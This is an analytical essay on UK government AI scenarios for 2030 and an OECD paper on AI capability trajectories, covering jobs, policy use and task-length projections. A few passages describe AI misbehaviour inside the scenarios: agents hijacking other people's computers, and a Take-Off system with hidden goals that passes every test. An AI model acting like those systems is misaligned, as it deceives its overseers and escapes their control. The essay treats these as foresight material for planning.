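| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 21st century | A sizeable minority | Considerable gain |
| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s | About half | Boom |
| Transformation Economy | Unprecedented | The majority | Growth falls |
| Take-Off | Unprecedentedly fast | Most | Rapid growth, mainly benefiting the rich |

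Suppose an accountancy firm employs 100 payroll clerks and AI doubles the work each can do. The number of clerks it needs is:

clerks = total work ÷ work per clerk

In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more. If this firm wins enough new clients to double its total work, it still needs 100 clerks. In Transformation Economy, firms mostly use AI to cut staff. If the total work stays the same, the firm needs 50 clerks and dismisses the other 50. The team assumes that only half of displaced workers find new jobs, so 25 stay unemployed, and many of the other 25 take a pay cut.

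Knock-on effects then widen the gap. The clerks in Augmented Growth are more productive, so their pay rises and they spend more in restaurants and on their homes. This creates work in hospitality and construction, which AI affects less. In Transformation Economy, people who have lost jobs or wages spend less, so other businesses lose customers. This cancels out almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. British firms also pay American companies for the AI, so part of the profit leaves the country. The government collects less income tax and spends more on welfare.

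Three things keep people employed in Augmented Growth: the law, people's continuing desire for a human to be involved, and a scarcity of computing power that forces firms to choose where to use AI. A government that built data centres faster to increase growth might therefore weaken one of the protections for jobs. But a shortage of domestic computing power is also one reason the UK loses profits to other countries in Transformation Economy.

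The assumptions are reasonable but so far only a narrative. When the scenarios were published, the government was still developing models of how automation affects productivity and growth. The scenarios with the most adoption and job losses also depend on several conditions that the team calls highly uncertain. Investment in computing must accelerate worldwide, AI must become much cheaper than employing a person, and the UK must keep its access to foreign models. These scenarios also require that neither public backlash nor large-scale redistribution, such as a basic income, interferes.

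Take-Off is the hardest scenario to follow. Unemployment is even higher than in Transformation Economy, and an American partnership controls the best AI, yet the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom. The team assumes that spending by the rich and heavy investment in British AI infrastructure keep demand up. The team doesn't clearly explain why investors would build so much in Britain in this scenario, while in Transformation Economy the profits mostly go abroad.

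The adoption figures are easier to believe. About one in four UK firms used AI in 2026, more than double the share in late 2023. Reaching half by 2030, as in Augmented Growth, would take one more doubling in about four years, a slower pace than the recent one. Still, fewer than a third of employees in those firms used AI, and the scenario requires much deeper use. The report's wording is also too loose in places for a department trying to estimate future tax revenue. For example, the economic gain in Open Frontier is "modest" in the summary but "considerable" in the assumptions.

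### What changed since 2023, and why

The Government Office for Science kept the basic method but rewrote all the narratives and the evidence behind them. Peer reviewers' comments led it to separate labour displacement from AI adoption, which the old axis had combined. This was a clear improvement, because the old axes couldn't have shown how Augmented Growth and Take-Off differ. Both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement and Take-Off scores 5.

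The team also moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, from the access axis to the capability axis, since they mostly affect how fast AI improves. It renamed "safety" as "security" and "use" as "adoption". Six axes with two ends each would give 64 combinations, compared with 32 in 2023, but the team doesn't describe another round of eliminating combinations and voting, so it probably revised the five old scenarios.

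An annex to the report, Annex C, matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor and explains some of the changes in the scores. Setting the two editions side by side shows several other changes that the annex doesn't mention:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Changes the annex explains | Changes it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1, adoption 2 to 1 | None |
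| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 | None |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption 3 to 5 | Capability 4 to 3, security 5 to 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security 4 to 1, cooperation 2 to 1 | Access 1 to 2, adoption 5 to 4 |

Augmented Growth replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, the 2023 scenario in which open-source developers release powerful agents that hijack other people's computers. The team merged that scenario into Take-Off because it overlapped with Advanced AI on a Knife Edge. Both were partly about misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its operators didn't intend. The merger made room for a favourable future without adding a sixth scenario and made the danger from misaligned AI easier to understand.

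However, the merger dropped the 2023 scenario with the highest scores for both capability and access. In the new set, no scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores above 3 for access, so departments can no longer use the set to plan for expert-level AI that anyone can download. Open Frontier covers part of this gap, because even its "slow" AI is better than human experts at cybersecurity.

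The second drawback is that the reader knows too much. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, GO-Science left open whether the system was safe, and evaluators had to decide what to do without knowing. In Take-Off, the narrator reveals that the system has hidden goals, although most people in the story don't know. Officials using the scenario in a workshop will find it easy to recommend switching the system off. It would be more useful to ask what evidence would persuade them to do that when every test looked fine and China was close behind.

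The 2026 narratives also have no equivalent of the old "key turning points in 2025". The team focused on outcomes in 2030 so that new models wouldn't quickly date the text, which is understandable after what happened to the first edition. But the turning points helped readers tell which scenario the world was moving towards. The team now asks departments to work out for themselves what to measure.

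### Why the scores can't be compared across editions

The range of AI capability considered plausible for 2030 has shifted a lot in three years. A capability score of 1 now means AI "substantially more capable" than the systems available in June 2026. The Government Office for Science explains that 1 and 5 mark the ends of the plausible range, not the lowest and highest levels imaginable.

In AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario that scored 1, AI still made factual errors in its writing and struggled with multi-step tasks. In Slow Burn, which also scores 1, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms expert programmers. Open Frontier has a lower capability score than its predecessor, which scored 3, but its AI is more capable. The predecessor's AI was mainly good at making convincing videos, voices and text, while Open Frontier's can run cyberattacks for weeks and contribute to drug discovery.

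The scales on the other axes have also shifted. Slow Burn's adoption score of 1 still means widespread use, because so many people were already using AI by 2026. The annex obscures this by describing scores as "lowered" or "raised", as if both editions used the same scale. Comparing the descriptions rather than the scores is therefore the better way to see how official expectations changed between 2023 and 2026.

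Slow Burn's access score is also inconsistent. The narrative's heading gives it as 3, both on the web page and in the PDF from the Government Office for Science, but Annex C says the team changed it from 1 to 2. The 3 is probably correct, since the written description of the scenario's chart also puts the score at about 3, and the annex may have kept a number from an earlier draft. The discrepancy hardly matters for a workshop discussion, but it would matter to anyone using the scores as data.

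### Limitations the team acknowledges

The Government Office for Science calls its approach "techno-political" because the six axes are mostly about technology, the economy and relations between countries. None of the axes is about loneliness, inequality or education, but the narratives mention them, and the team suggests that departments develop them further. The team also acknowledges that it focused more on whether people lose their jobs than on how good or secure the remaining jobs are.

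Shortages of energy, data or computing power could also restrict AI in many more futures than the scenarios suggest. Public trust might be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led the government to intervene. The policy-off rule stops the scenarios from exploring such intervention, so voters can protest against AI and elect populists who oppose it, but the British government never responds.

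The team says several times that the scenarios aren't predictions, but some of its key findings are. It states that AI will continue to improve, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier and AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. Two scenarios conflict with these expectations. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and in Slow Burn, AI adds very little to the economy. The team therefore seems to consider some of its scenarios less likely than others, though it doesn't say how much less likely.

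The most important limitation is probably the assumption that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable. The team concedes that this may be wrong, since laws, habits or restricted access could keep adoption low even if AI became extremely capable, and fewer people would then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios describes such a future, so a department that wants to plan for one will have to write its own. Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but this combination disappeared in the merger.

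## Which UK decisions have used the scenarios?

The Government Office for Science says that its first AI scenarios "have been used widely across government" and are in regular demand. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, adds that officials have stress-tested policies against them. Neither she nor her office lists those policies or explains what changed as a result.

Policy use of the scenarios has four levels: officials read them, cite them, use them in an exercise, or change a decision because of them. The claim is easy to believe at the lowest level, since the 13 departments and agencies that took part in the 2026 workshops at least know that the work exists. But a department may have helped write a scenario without testing a policy against it.

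The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also has limited means of tracking how departments use its scenarios. According to its *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* page, it offers public servants a monthly introductory session, followed by slots to discuss individual projects, and can "sometimes" give priority projects more help. Departments can also hire outside suppliers through a framework GO-Science set up or use their own futures specialists, so they could complete an exercise without GO-Science learning the outcome.

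McLean wants the scenarios to be a shared baseline across government, but other government foresight teams also write about AI's future. In *How AI will reshape government analysis*, Ancell, head of foresight at the Cabinet Office's Joint Data and Analysis Centre, considers separate futures for government analysts, in which people lead the analysis, AI assists them, or AI drives the work.

### The health department's exercise

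The best-documented user is the Department of Health and Social Care. Two of its officials supplied a case study for the 2026 report. Their team wanted to test the department's current strategies, find where they might fail, and identify actions that would make sense in several futures. The team adapted the existing scenarios rather than writing new ones.

The team first took high AI capability as given. In its view, the important question for health and care was how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI and benefit from it, and whether such AI would exist at all mattered less. It then reinterpreted four of the other critical uncertainties:

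| Uncertainty | What GO-Science asks | What the health department asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Who controls the best AI, and who can afford it? | Can the health system deploy AI at scale, and whom would it then depend on? |
| Security | Does AI stay under control, and how much can criminals exploit it? | Can governance manage the risks without making the UK less competitive? |
| Adoption | How widely do people use AI, and how much autonomy do they give it? | How deeply do services integrate AI, and does this build British capability or tie them to one supplier's platform? |
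| Global cooperation | Do countries cooperate on AI or come into conflict? | Does the UK build its AI or buy it, and how much influence does it have over international standards? |

Most of these changes replace a question about the world with one that a health official could act on. The exception is the new security question. GO-Science asks whether AI systems will misbehave, while the health department asks whether the rules for them will be too burdensome. But a hospital that relies on AI to prioritise emergency patients has to plan for the system failing, however good or bad the rules are. The department's list omits the sixth uncertainty, labour displacement, although the team later looked at effects on the workforce.

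The team kept three of the five scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended each one further into the future to see how the health system would cope with more extreme but plausible conditions. It then asked the same questions about all three so that it could compare them. Some questions were strategic, such as whether the UK was ready for that future and would keep control of the value AI created. Others covered the effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity.

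Finally, the team interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and officials from across government. It asked them whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and dangers each would bring for health and care. The team anonymised the transcripts and labelled passages by topic to find recurring themes. It used the results to refine the scenarios while keeping GO-Science's underlying logic.

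This is more careful than the single workshop that GO-Science describes as rough and ready. The interviews gave people who run or regulate services a chance to object to a future that made no sense to them. But the department doesn't say how many people it interviewed or what they said, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the interviews made.

The exercise clearly reaches the third level, use by a team, but there is no sign that it reaches the fourth. The officials end their account with the refined scenarios and don't name any strategy that the team tested, any action that worked in all three futures, or any decision that followed.

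The case also does little to support the claim of wide use, because that claim is about the 2023 scenarios. Augmented Growth was new in the 2026 edition, so the health team must have used the new set, presumably in draft.

### What the department lost with the slow futures

Dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier removed more than slow progress. The lowest and highest scores on each axis show what else went with them:

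| Axis | All five scenarios | The three the department kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Access | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Security | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Adoption | 1 to 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Labour displacement | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Global cooperation | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

The biggest omission is low adoption. The department named the depth of AI integration as one of its main uncertainties, then kept only scenarios with high adoption. The team may have varied adoption within the scenarios when it extended them, but it doesn't mention doing so.

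Low adoption of AI is a real possibility in health care. The King's Fund, a health think tank, reports in *Implementation and scaling of AI in health and social care* that most of the AI tools developers are building and piloting for health care are not at the technical frontier. It is more concerned about whether the NHS can spread such tools beyond its most digitally advanced providers. The NHS's 10 Year Health Plan includes an aspiration to integrate AI into most clinical pathways. That seems an obvious strategy to stress-test, and the most useful scenario would be one in which hospitals have good AI but mostly fail to use it.

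Suppose the department were considering training fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans by the mid-2030s. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI is reliable and widely used, so the plan might look sensible. In Take-Off, hospitals would use the AI, but it might not be trustworthy. In Slow Burn, legal liability and public opposition hold AI back in health care, and the AI still sometimes needs people to step in. The NHS would then be short of radiologists for years, because they take that long to train. A department that had tested the plan only against the three high-adoption futures could easily miss this.

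Leaving out Open Frontier is a loss for a different reason. The department wanted to know whether AI would tie the health service to one supplier's platform. Open Frontier is the only scenario in the set with a high score for access, and its cheap open-weight models would make it easier for hospitals to switch suppliers or run AI themselves. Without it, the department can't assess how its dependence on suppliers would change if good alternatives were available.

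Assuming high capability is still defensible, because even GO-Science's lowest capability score describes AI well beyond that of mid-2026, and a health department has almost no influence over the pace of AI research. The mistake was to assume that adoption would rise with capability, which GO-Science warns may not happen. A fourth scenario, in which AI is very capable but patients distrust it and hospital IT systems can't run it, would have mostly fixed this.

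### Traces in government papers

The papers for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which included short versions of the first scenarios, carried a note from DSIT saying they did not represent government policy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, discussed the papers' findings in a speech. The magazine Big Issue set Sunak's remarks beside a passage from the scenarios in which disruption at work leads to "a fierce public debate about the future of education and work". Sunak called it "too simple" to say that AI would take people's jobs and asked the public to think of AI as a "co-pilot". Sunak's response counts as citation, the second level, though he was responding to the papers as a whole and may not have thought much about the scenarios.

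The summit's declaration is a short diplomatic text without footnotes, so readers can't tell from it what its drafters had read. They had probably settled most of the wording before the scenarios came out. The decision to create the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, is a better candidate. Sunak announced it at around the same time, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months before it published the scenarios.

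In January 2025 the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology secretary had commissioned from Matt Clifford. Clifford's case for investment resembles a small stress test because it considers two possibilities. If AI progress slows, he argues, Britain still gains from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and skills. If progress continues, a country with a stake in advanced AI could help to shape it, while others would have to accept decisions made abroad. Clifford expects underinvesting to do far more harm than overinvesting and calls this an "asymmetric bet".

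Clifford doesn't mention GO-Science in his argument, and he wouldn't have needed scenarios to think of it. He extrapolates continued progress from growth in computing power. Developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and Clifford thought similar growth likely by 2029. The two futures in his argument differ only in how fast AI improves. GO-Science had varied four other factors in 2023, and in one of its scenarios AI mostly works as intended but total employment falls. A plan to spread AI quickly through the economy is riskier in that future. The scenarios could have added that risk to the argument, but nothing in Clifford's reasoning places the plan at any of the four levels.

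Clifford also recommended a cross-government team to scan for new AI capabilities and uses. The team would help departments find AI worth piloting, which is much shorter-term work than writing scenarios for 2030.

There is a stronger sign of use in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and GO-Science developed it together to cover 26 long-term risks, from terrorism to plant pests. They drew on "pre-existing government scenarios" and ran workshops on subjects that had none. The analysis doesn't name the scenarios. Its AI chapter cites GO-Science's 2023 summit paper only for what AI could already do, such as passing exams.

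The same chapter's wording suggests a closer connection. The team warns that unemployment caused by AI could ignite "public discussions about the future of work and education", which is very close to the passage in the 2023 scenarios that Big Issue quoted. The team probably reused it. If so, the scenarios helped to shape an official risk assessment, and the case reaches the third level. But GO-Science was a co-author, so this is partly a foresight unit reusing its own work. The chapter's responses to AI risk, including the AI Security Institute and an AI security research laboratory announced in 2024, were also already under way.

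In January 2026, DSIT's AI and Future of Work Unit reviewed the evidence on jobs in the UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026). None of the assessment's 21 footnotes refers to the scenarios, although one of the 2023 scenarios is about AI disrupting the workforce. The unit would seem a natural user of both sets of scenarios, since DSIT contributed to them.

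The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the unit was mainly asking what AI had already done to employment, and a scenario can't answer that. For example, it reported that between 2022 and 2025 British job adverts fell by 38% in occupations highly exposed to AI and by 21% in less exposed ones, and it cautioned that AI might not be the cause.

The scenarios would have been more useful when the unit chose what to monitor. Before the 2026 scenarios came out, it proposed six groups of indicators, including AI capabilities, business adoption and the creation of new jobs. The unit could still use these to help show which scenario Britain is moving towards. For instance, rising adoption with stable employment would look like Augmented Growth, while rising adoption with a collapse in entry-level hiring would look more like Transformation Economy.

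### What ministers told Parliament

On 8 July 2026, about three weeks after GO-Science published the new scenarios, MPs asked ministers about them. It was the last session in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) inquiry.

Charlie Maynard read out GO-Science's finding that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention" and asked what a proportionate response would be. Kanishka Narayan, a minister at DSIT, replied that this was one of several scenarios and "a pretty low-probability scenario", but that the possible damage was great enough to take it very seriously.

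The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so this was the minister's own judgement. Maynard had also quoted a finding that the team drew from all the scenarios, and a warning that AI could do significant harm even without dramatic progress. Narayan had a point, since Take-Off is the only one of the five narratives that includes an existential threat. But the exchange shows how easily a minister can discount an unwelcome scenario when it has no published probability.

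Narayan then described the government's response, saying that the AI Security Institute studies how people could lose control of AI and shares its findings with the security agencies. Narayan also said that Britain needed to invest more in AI, and that it had to make society more resilient because British law can't reach the increasingly capable open models coming out of China. The last argument would suit a discussion of Open Frontier. But Narayan didn't connect any of these policies to the scenarios, and the AI Security Institute is older than the 2026 set.

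Another member of the committee, Justin Madders, asked whether the business department favoured one of the five scenarios and whether its approach to regulation would depend on which one it was aiming for. Blair McDougall, a business minister, said the priority was regulation that encouraged innovation and investment, and left the regulation of AI to Narayan. Departments are supposed to test a policy against all five scenarios rather than favour one, so the question slightly misunderstood their purpose. The ministers could still have named a policy they had tested, but none of them did, even though McDougall's department had taken part in the scenario workshops.

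Madders also complained that the AI and Future of Work Unit had produced little apart from a press release in January, and asked about its staffing, meetings and output. His complaint seems to overlook the unit's January assessment. Narayan replied that the government had since expanded the unit into an AI Economics Institute, chaired by the Nobel prize-winning economist Simon Johnson. The institute had published its first significant work a few weeks earlier, on tracking AI's effect on jobs in real time, and was still recruiting. Narayan offered to send the committee the latest headcount.

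The hearing belongs at the second level, citation, because MPs cited the scenarios when questioning ministers. This isn't among the uses GO-Science recommends, but it may be one of the more valuable ones, since a minister can ignore an internal workshop more easily than a question in a public hearing.

### No influence, or no record?

Officials could have changed a decision because of the scenarios without leaving any public trace. They advise ministers in private, and freedom of information law often allows departments to withhold material about how they form policy. An idea that a department drops after a stress test may never appear in print. If the Treasury tested its tax revenue plans against the Transformation Economy scenario and set aside a larger reserve as a result, the public would see the reserve in the budget but not the reason for it.

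The 2026 scenarios are less than six months old, so many departments will not have finished a policy that they began after reading them. It is too early to count the lack of published decisions against the new scenarios.

The 2023 scenarios have had much longer to influence policy. Officials could presumably use the full report well before its delayed publication in April 2025. If the scenarios had changed an important policy in that time, GO-Science would have had a strong incentive to mention it in the 2026 report. Instead, it featured the health department's exercise without reporting a result. GO-Science may have included the case to show other departments how to adapt the scenarios rather than to prove their impact, and a more impressive example might have been confidential. Even so, the lack of one makes it less likely that the 2023 scenarios changed a major decision, although it is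 only weak evidence against smaller changes.

Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), written for civil servants, explains how departments could use the scenarios but gives no example of a department that has used them.

Departments could keep better records without publishing confidential advice. After a stress test, a department could note which option it preferred beforehand, how that option performed in each scenario, and what the department then changed. It could publish the note once the policy was public. The health department could do this for its own exercise, perhaps starting with the plan to integrate AI into most clinical pathways. MPs could also ask ministers to name one policy they changed after testing it, and to show the earlier version.

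## How does the OECD describe AI capability in 2030?

The British scenarios combine AI's abilities with jobs, security and world politics. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper published four months earlier, on 3 February 2026, covers only what the most advanced AI might be able to do by 2030. Hamish Hobbs drafted it in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, working closely with colleagues there and in the organisation's AI division. It uses evidence available up to October 2025. It is a working paper, so it doesn't represent the official views of the OECD or its member governments.

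The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures began by imagining desirable and undesirable futures and looking for actions that would lead to the good ones, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024). By March 2025, the group had agreed to look at how AI itself may evolve, as well as its effects on particular sectors (OECD, 2025). It later reviewed the draft scenarios.

To build the scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed nine experts, mapped the forces behind AI progress and extended recent trends. They mainly varied how far AI gets by 2030, so they had no grid of combinations to narrow down, as the British team did in 2023. Leaving out the consequences of AI progress also makes the scenarios easier to check, since nobody has to guess how employers or ministers will react. But a labour department would have to work out the effect on jobs itself.

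### Four classes of progress

Hobbs and colleagues call their scenarios "classes" because each covers many possible futures. They describe each class partly by the human help AI still needs.

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of mid-2030 is much like that of 2025, although it is easier to use and built into more products. It quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but it still makes things up. People have to give it detailed instructions and background, then check the result. It loses track during longer tasks and can't take part smoothly in group conversations.

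In the Progress Slows scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It reasons about maths and science at a researcher's level, and it can carry out well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, including simple interactions with other people on the user's behalf. People still have to define the task, give detailed guidance and review important decisions. The AI learns new skills poorly after its release.

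In the Progress Continues scenario, AI can do many professional tasks that take a person about a month, such as a software project, as long as all the work is digital. People set the general direction and limits, and the AI works mostly by itself within them, dealing with several people and learning on the job to some extent.

In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks. It pursues broad strategic goals, revises them when circumstances change, and works with people where necessary. Robots can do complex jobs in many industries, but they still do most of them worse than people unless they were built for that job.

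In a payroll office, the scenarios might look like this. If progress stalls, a clerk asks AI to look for errors in a spreadsheet, then checks its answer. If it slows, the clerk gives AI careful instructions for the monthly pay run and approves the result. If it continues, a manager asks for everyone to be paid correctly and on time, and the AI follows up on missing timesheets. If it accelerates, the AI might redesign the whole system after a change in tax law.

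Each class comes with a historical comparison. The speed of passenger aircraft levelled off after 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed once scientists had found the easy ones, computer chips improved steadily for five decades, and DNA sequencing got cheaper at an accelerating rate. The examples show that technologies can follow any of these paths, but they don't help predict which one AI will take. Aircraft designers ran into the sound barrier and steeply rising drag, but nobody has identified an equally firm limit for AI before 2030.

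### Nine abilities, scored from 1 to 5

To make the classes more precise, Hobbs and colleagues use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed. The indicators are still a beta, or trial, version. They rate nine human abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical and describe the best systems in each class:

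| Ability | What it covers | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Understanding and producing speech and text | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | Reading social cues and responding to them | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | Reasoning in several steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | Deliberately producing new and valuable work | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
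| Metacognition and critical thinking | Checking its own reasoning and knowing how confident to be | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Acquiring, storing and retrieving information | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | Interpreting varied scenes | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | Acting independently in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

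Scoring in whole numbers obscures a lot of progress. Language and social interaction each get the same score whether progress slows or continues, although the descriptions of the two scenario classes differ noticeably. The starting scores reflect AI in late 2024, but the paper also uses them as the baseline for 2025. During 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a test of well-specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, expert graders judged a leading AI's work as good as or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. Either the scale is too coarse to register these advances, or the baseline was already out of date.

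Still, nine scores are more useful than one for a department that cares about a particular kind of work. A care service, for example, can look at the scores for physical manipulation and social interaction, which a tax office can mostly ignore.

### Forgetful AI

The four main classes assume that AI's different abilities keep improving at roughly their recent relative rates. Each class also has two variants that cover cases where they don't. For example, in Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, AI gets much better at most things but developers never find a good way to give it a lasting memory.

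Its score for knowledge, learning and memory falls from 4 to 3, which lowers two others. Social interaction drops from 3 to 2 because relationships depend on remembering people, and problem solving drops from 4 to 3 because harder problems depend on remembering the context. The other six scores stay the same. Hobbs and colleagues write that advanced language skills also weaken, but the language score remains at 4, presumably because the loss is less than a full level.

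Suppose a payroll office uses this AI. It can complete a complicated pay run and notice most of its own mistakes. But one department always reports overtime a week late, and someone has to tell the AI this again every month. The office could keep a file of such facts for the AI to read, though in this variant the AI struggles to find the right fact in a large file. The office might keep its payroll clerk largely because the clerk remembers these facts.

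Forgetful AI is worse at social interaction than the AI in Progress Slows but better at creativity, metacognition, vision and both physical abilities, so it isn't simply a midpoint between slow and continued progress. The British scenarios use a single capability score, which can't represent this mix of strengths and weaknesses.

Digital-Only AI, the other variant of Progress Continues, has the same high cognitive scores but is one level lower in vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. At the top of the range, the artificial general intelligence variant scores 5 on every ability, and the superintelligence variant exceeds 5 on the seven non-physical abilities.

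### How long a task could AI complete?

Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate METR's time horizons for seven kinds of task. For software, they start from GPT-5, which could complete 137-minute tasks with 50% success and 26-minute tasks with 80% success. (One passage gives 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17.) Both horizons had been doubling about every seven months. The paper's chart of the four futures uses the 80% horizon, but the scenario descriptions use the 50% horizon because the other kinds of task lacked data at 80%.

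The calculation is simple. From October 2025 to mid-2030 is about 56 months, enough for eight doublings at seven months each. At 80% success, Progress Continues therefore gives:

26 minutes × 2⁸ = 6,656 minutes ≈ 111 hours

The other classes start from the same 26 minutes and change how fast the doublings come. The last column below applies the paper's assumptions to the 80% horizon:

| Class | Assumption | Software tasks at 50% success, as published | At 80% success, calculated |
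| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 52 minutes |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 11 hours |
| Continues | A doubling every seven months | 24 days | About 111 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | More than a month |

The paper gives its horizons in 24-hour days, which are easy to mistake for working days. For example, it doubles a horizon of 741 minutes for science questions and lists the result, just under 25 hours, as one day. The 24 days in Progress Continues are therefore about 576 hours of labour, or 72 eight-hour days, which is more than three months of full-time work. At 80% success, the same class reaches only about 14 eight-hour days. The "month" in the scenario's description lies between these figures, and officials who quote it should say which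 success rate they mean.

The accelerating class has a stranger property. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time for all future doublings is finite:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Taken literally, the projection implies that AI could complete tasks of unlimited length by late 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping at one month, beyond which they assume that task length is no longer a useful measure. The projected date depends heavily on how much each doubling speeds up, and they call their figure of 10% "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that this future would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up, and that it might arrive in 2034 with 3% or by 2037 with none.

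The extrapolations outside software are even weaker. In the 2025 data, AI could do computer-use tasks lasting only about two minutes, but that horizon was doubling every four months. If this continued, AI could do computer-use tasks lasting more than a month by mid-2030 and would be further ahead there than in software. That projection is based on only a few data points on very short tasks, so it doesn't merit much confidence. The science projection is based on exam questions, which don't test month-long work. The paper appropriately describes the projections as illustrative and as one input among many.

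### What about computing power?

The task-length calculation doesn't include computing power. The doubling time is an input, so the 30% slowdown and the 10% speed-up don't come from any model of chips or electricity. The assumptions about computing power are in the stories instead.

Progress Continues assumes that computing power and data keep growing without meeting a serious limit before 2030, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Developers have more than quadrupled the computing power behind frontier models each year since 2010, and if they keep that up they could train a model with 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Quadrupling every year would get them there a little under seven years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. One such training run could draw about 6 gigawatts, while all the data centres in the US were drawing around 20, so developers would probably have to spread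 the work over several sites. Epoch AI expected electricity to start holding back growth around 2030, with chips and data possibly becoming a problem at about the same time or later.

Continued funding may be the more doubtful assumption. The cost of computing for a frontier model rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 170. Investors will pay for this only if better AI earns enough. One recent source of progress was also close to a limit. The computing power used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year, and the paper forecast that it would reach the total available in 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year.

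In Progress Slows, investors get disappointing returns and shortages make it harder to expand. Progress Stalls can follow from a hard technical limit, a collapse in investment, public caution or government policy. In Progress Accelerates, computing power keeps growing while researchers make breakthroughs and AI contributes more and more to its own development.

### Was the OECD right not to rule anything out?

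The paper's main finding is that the evidence up to October 2025 was "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". Hobbs and colleagues support this with arguments for and against each class of scenario and with the expert interviews, but they don't assign probabilities.

It is reasonable to keep the Progress Accelerates scenario on the list. The scenario depends partly on AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence on how much AI was already helping programmers was too mixed to settle whether that will happen. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks in the same amount of time. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

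Progress Stalls is harder to defend, and the paper itself contains the best arguments against it. The OECD considers it "likely" that researchers will make some advances in algorithms between 2025 and 2030, and likely that larger models and more reasoning training will bring at least small improvements. If both are likely, a plateau lasting almost five years is unlikely. The scenario's figure for software tasks, 4 hours, was already too low by the month of publication. METR's estimate for February 2026 was 12 hours, and even its lower bound was 5.3 hours. AI could still have stalled after that, or in social and physical skills, but the plateau would have to be higher than the one in the paper.

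The experts didn't consider the four classes equally likely either. The abilities they expected in 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought human-level AI or even superintelligence possible by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people for decades. The executive summary mentions their uncertainty but not that their expectations fell in the middle two classes. A minister who reads only the summary could conclude that a standstill is as likely as any other outcome.

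Nine experts are also a small group. Eight worked at universities, and the ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. Because none came from an AI company, the interviews were protected from the commercial incentives that GO-Science had worried about in 2023, but nobody in the group was building the next generation of models.

The classes also have a gap, which the OECD acknowledges. AI could improve quickly until 2027 and then stop, so its abilities in 2030 might match Progress Continues even though progress had stalled years before. This can happen because the classes are named for the speed of progress, while the scores describe the level of capability, which will usually matter more to officials planning for 2030.

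The finding is true in the narrow sense that none of the four futures was impossible in October 2025. But that is a weak claim, and it doesn't justify preparing equally for each.

### Into the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI and its risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes all four classes of scenario in its discussion of progress to 2030. Its summary, adapted in collaboration with the OECD, keeps the stories, causes and historical comparisons. It omits the indicator scores, the variants, the arguments for and against each class, and the experts' leaning towards the middle two.

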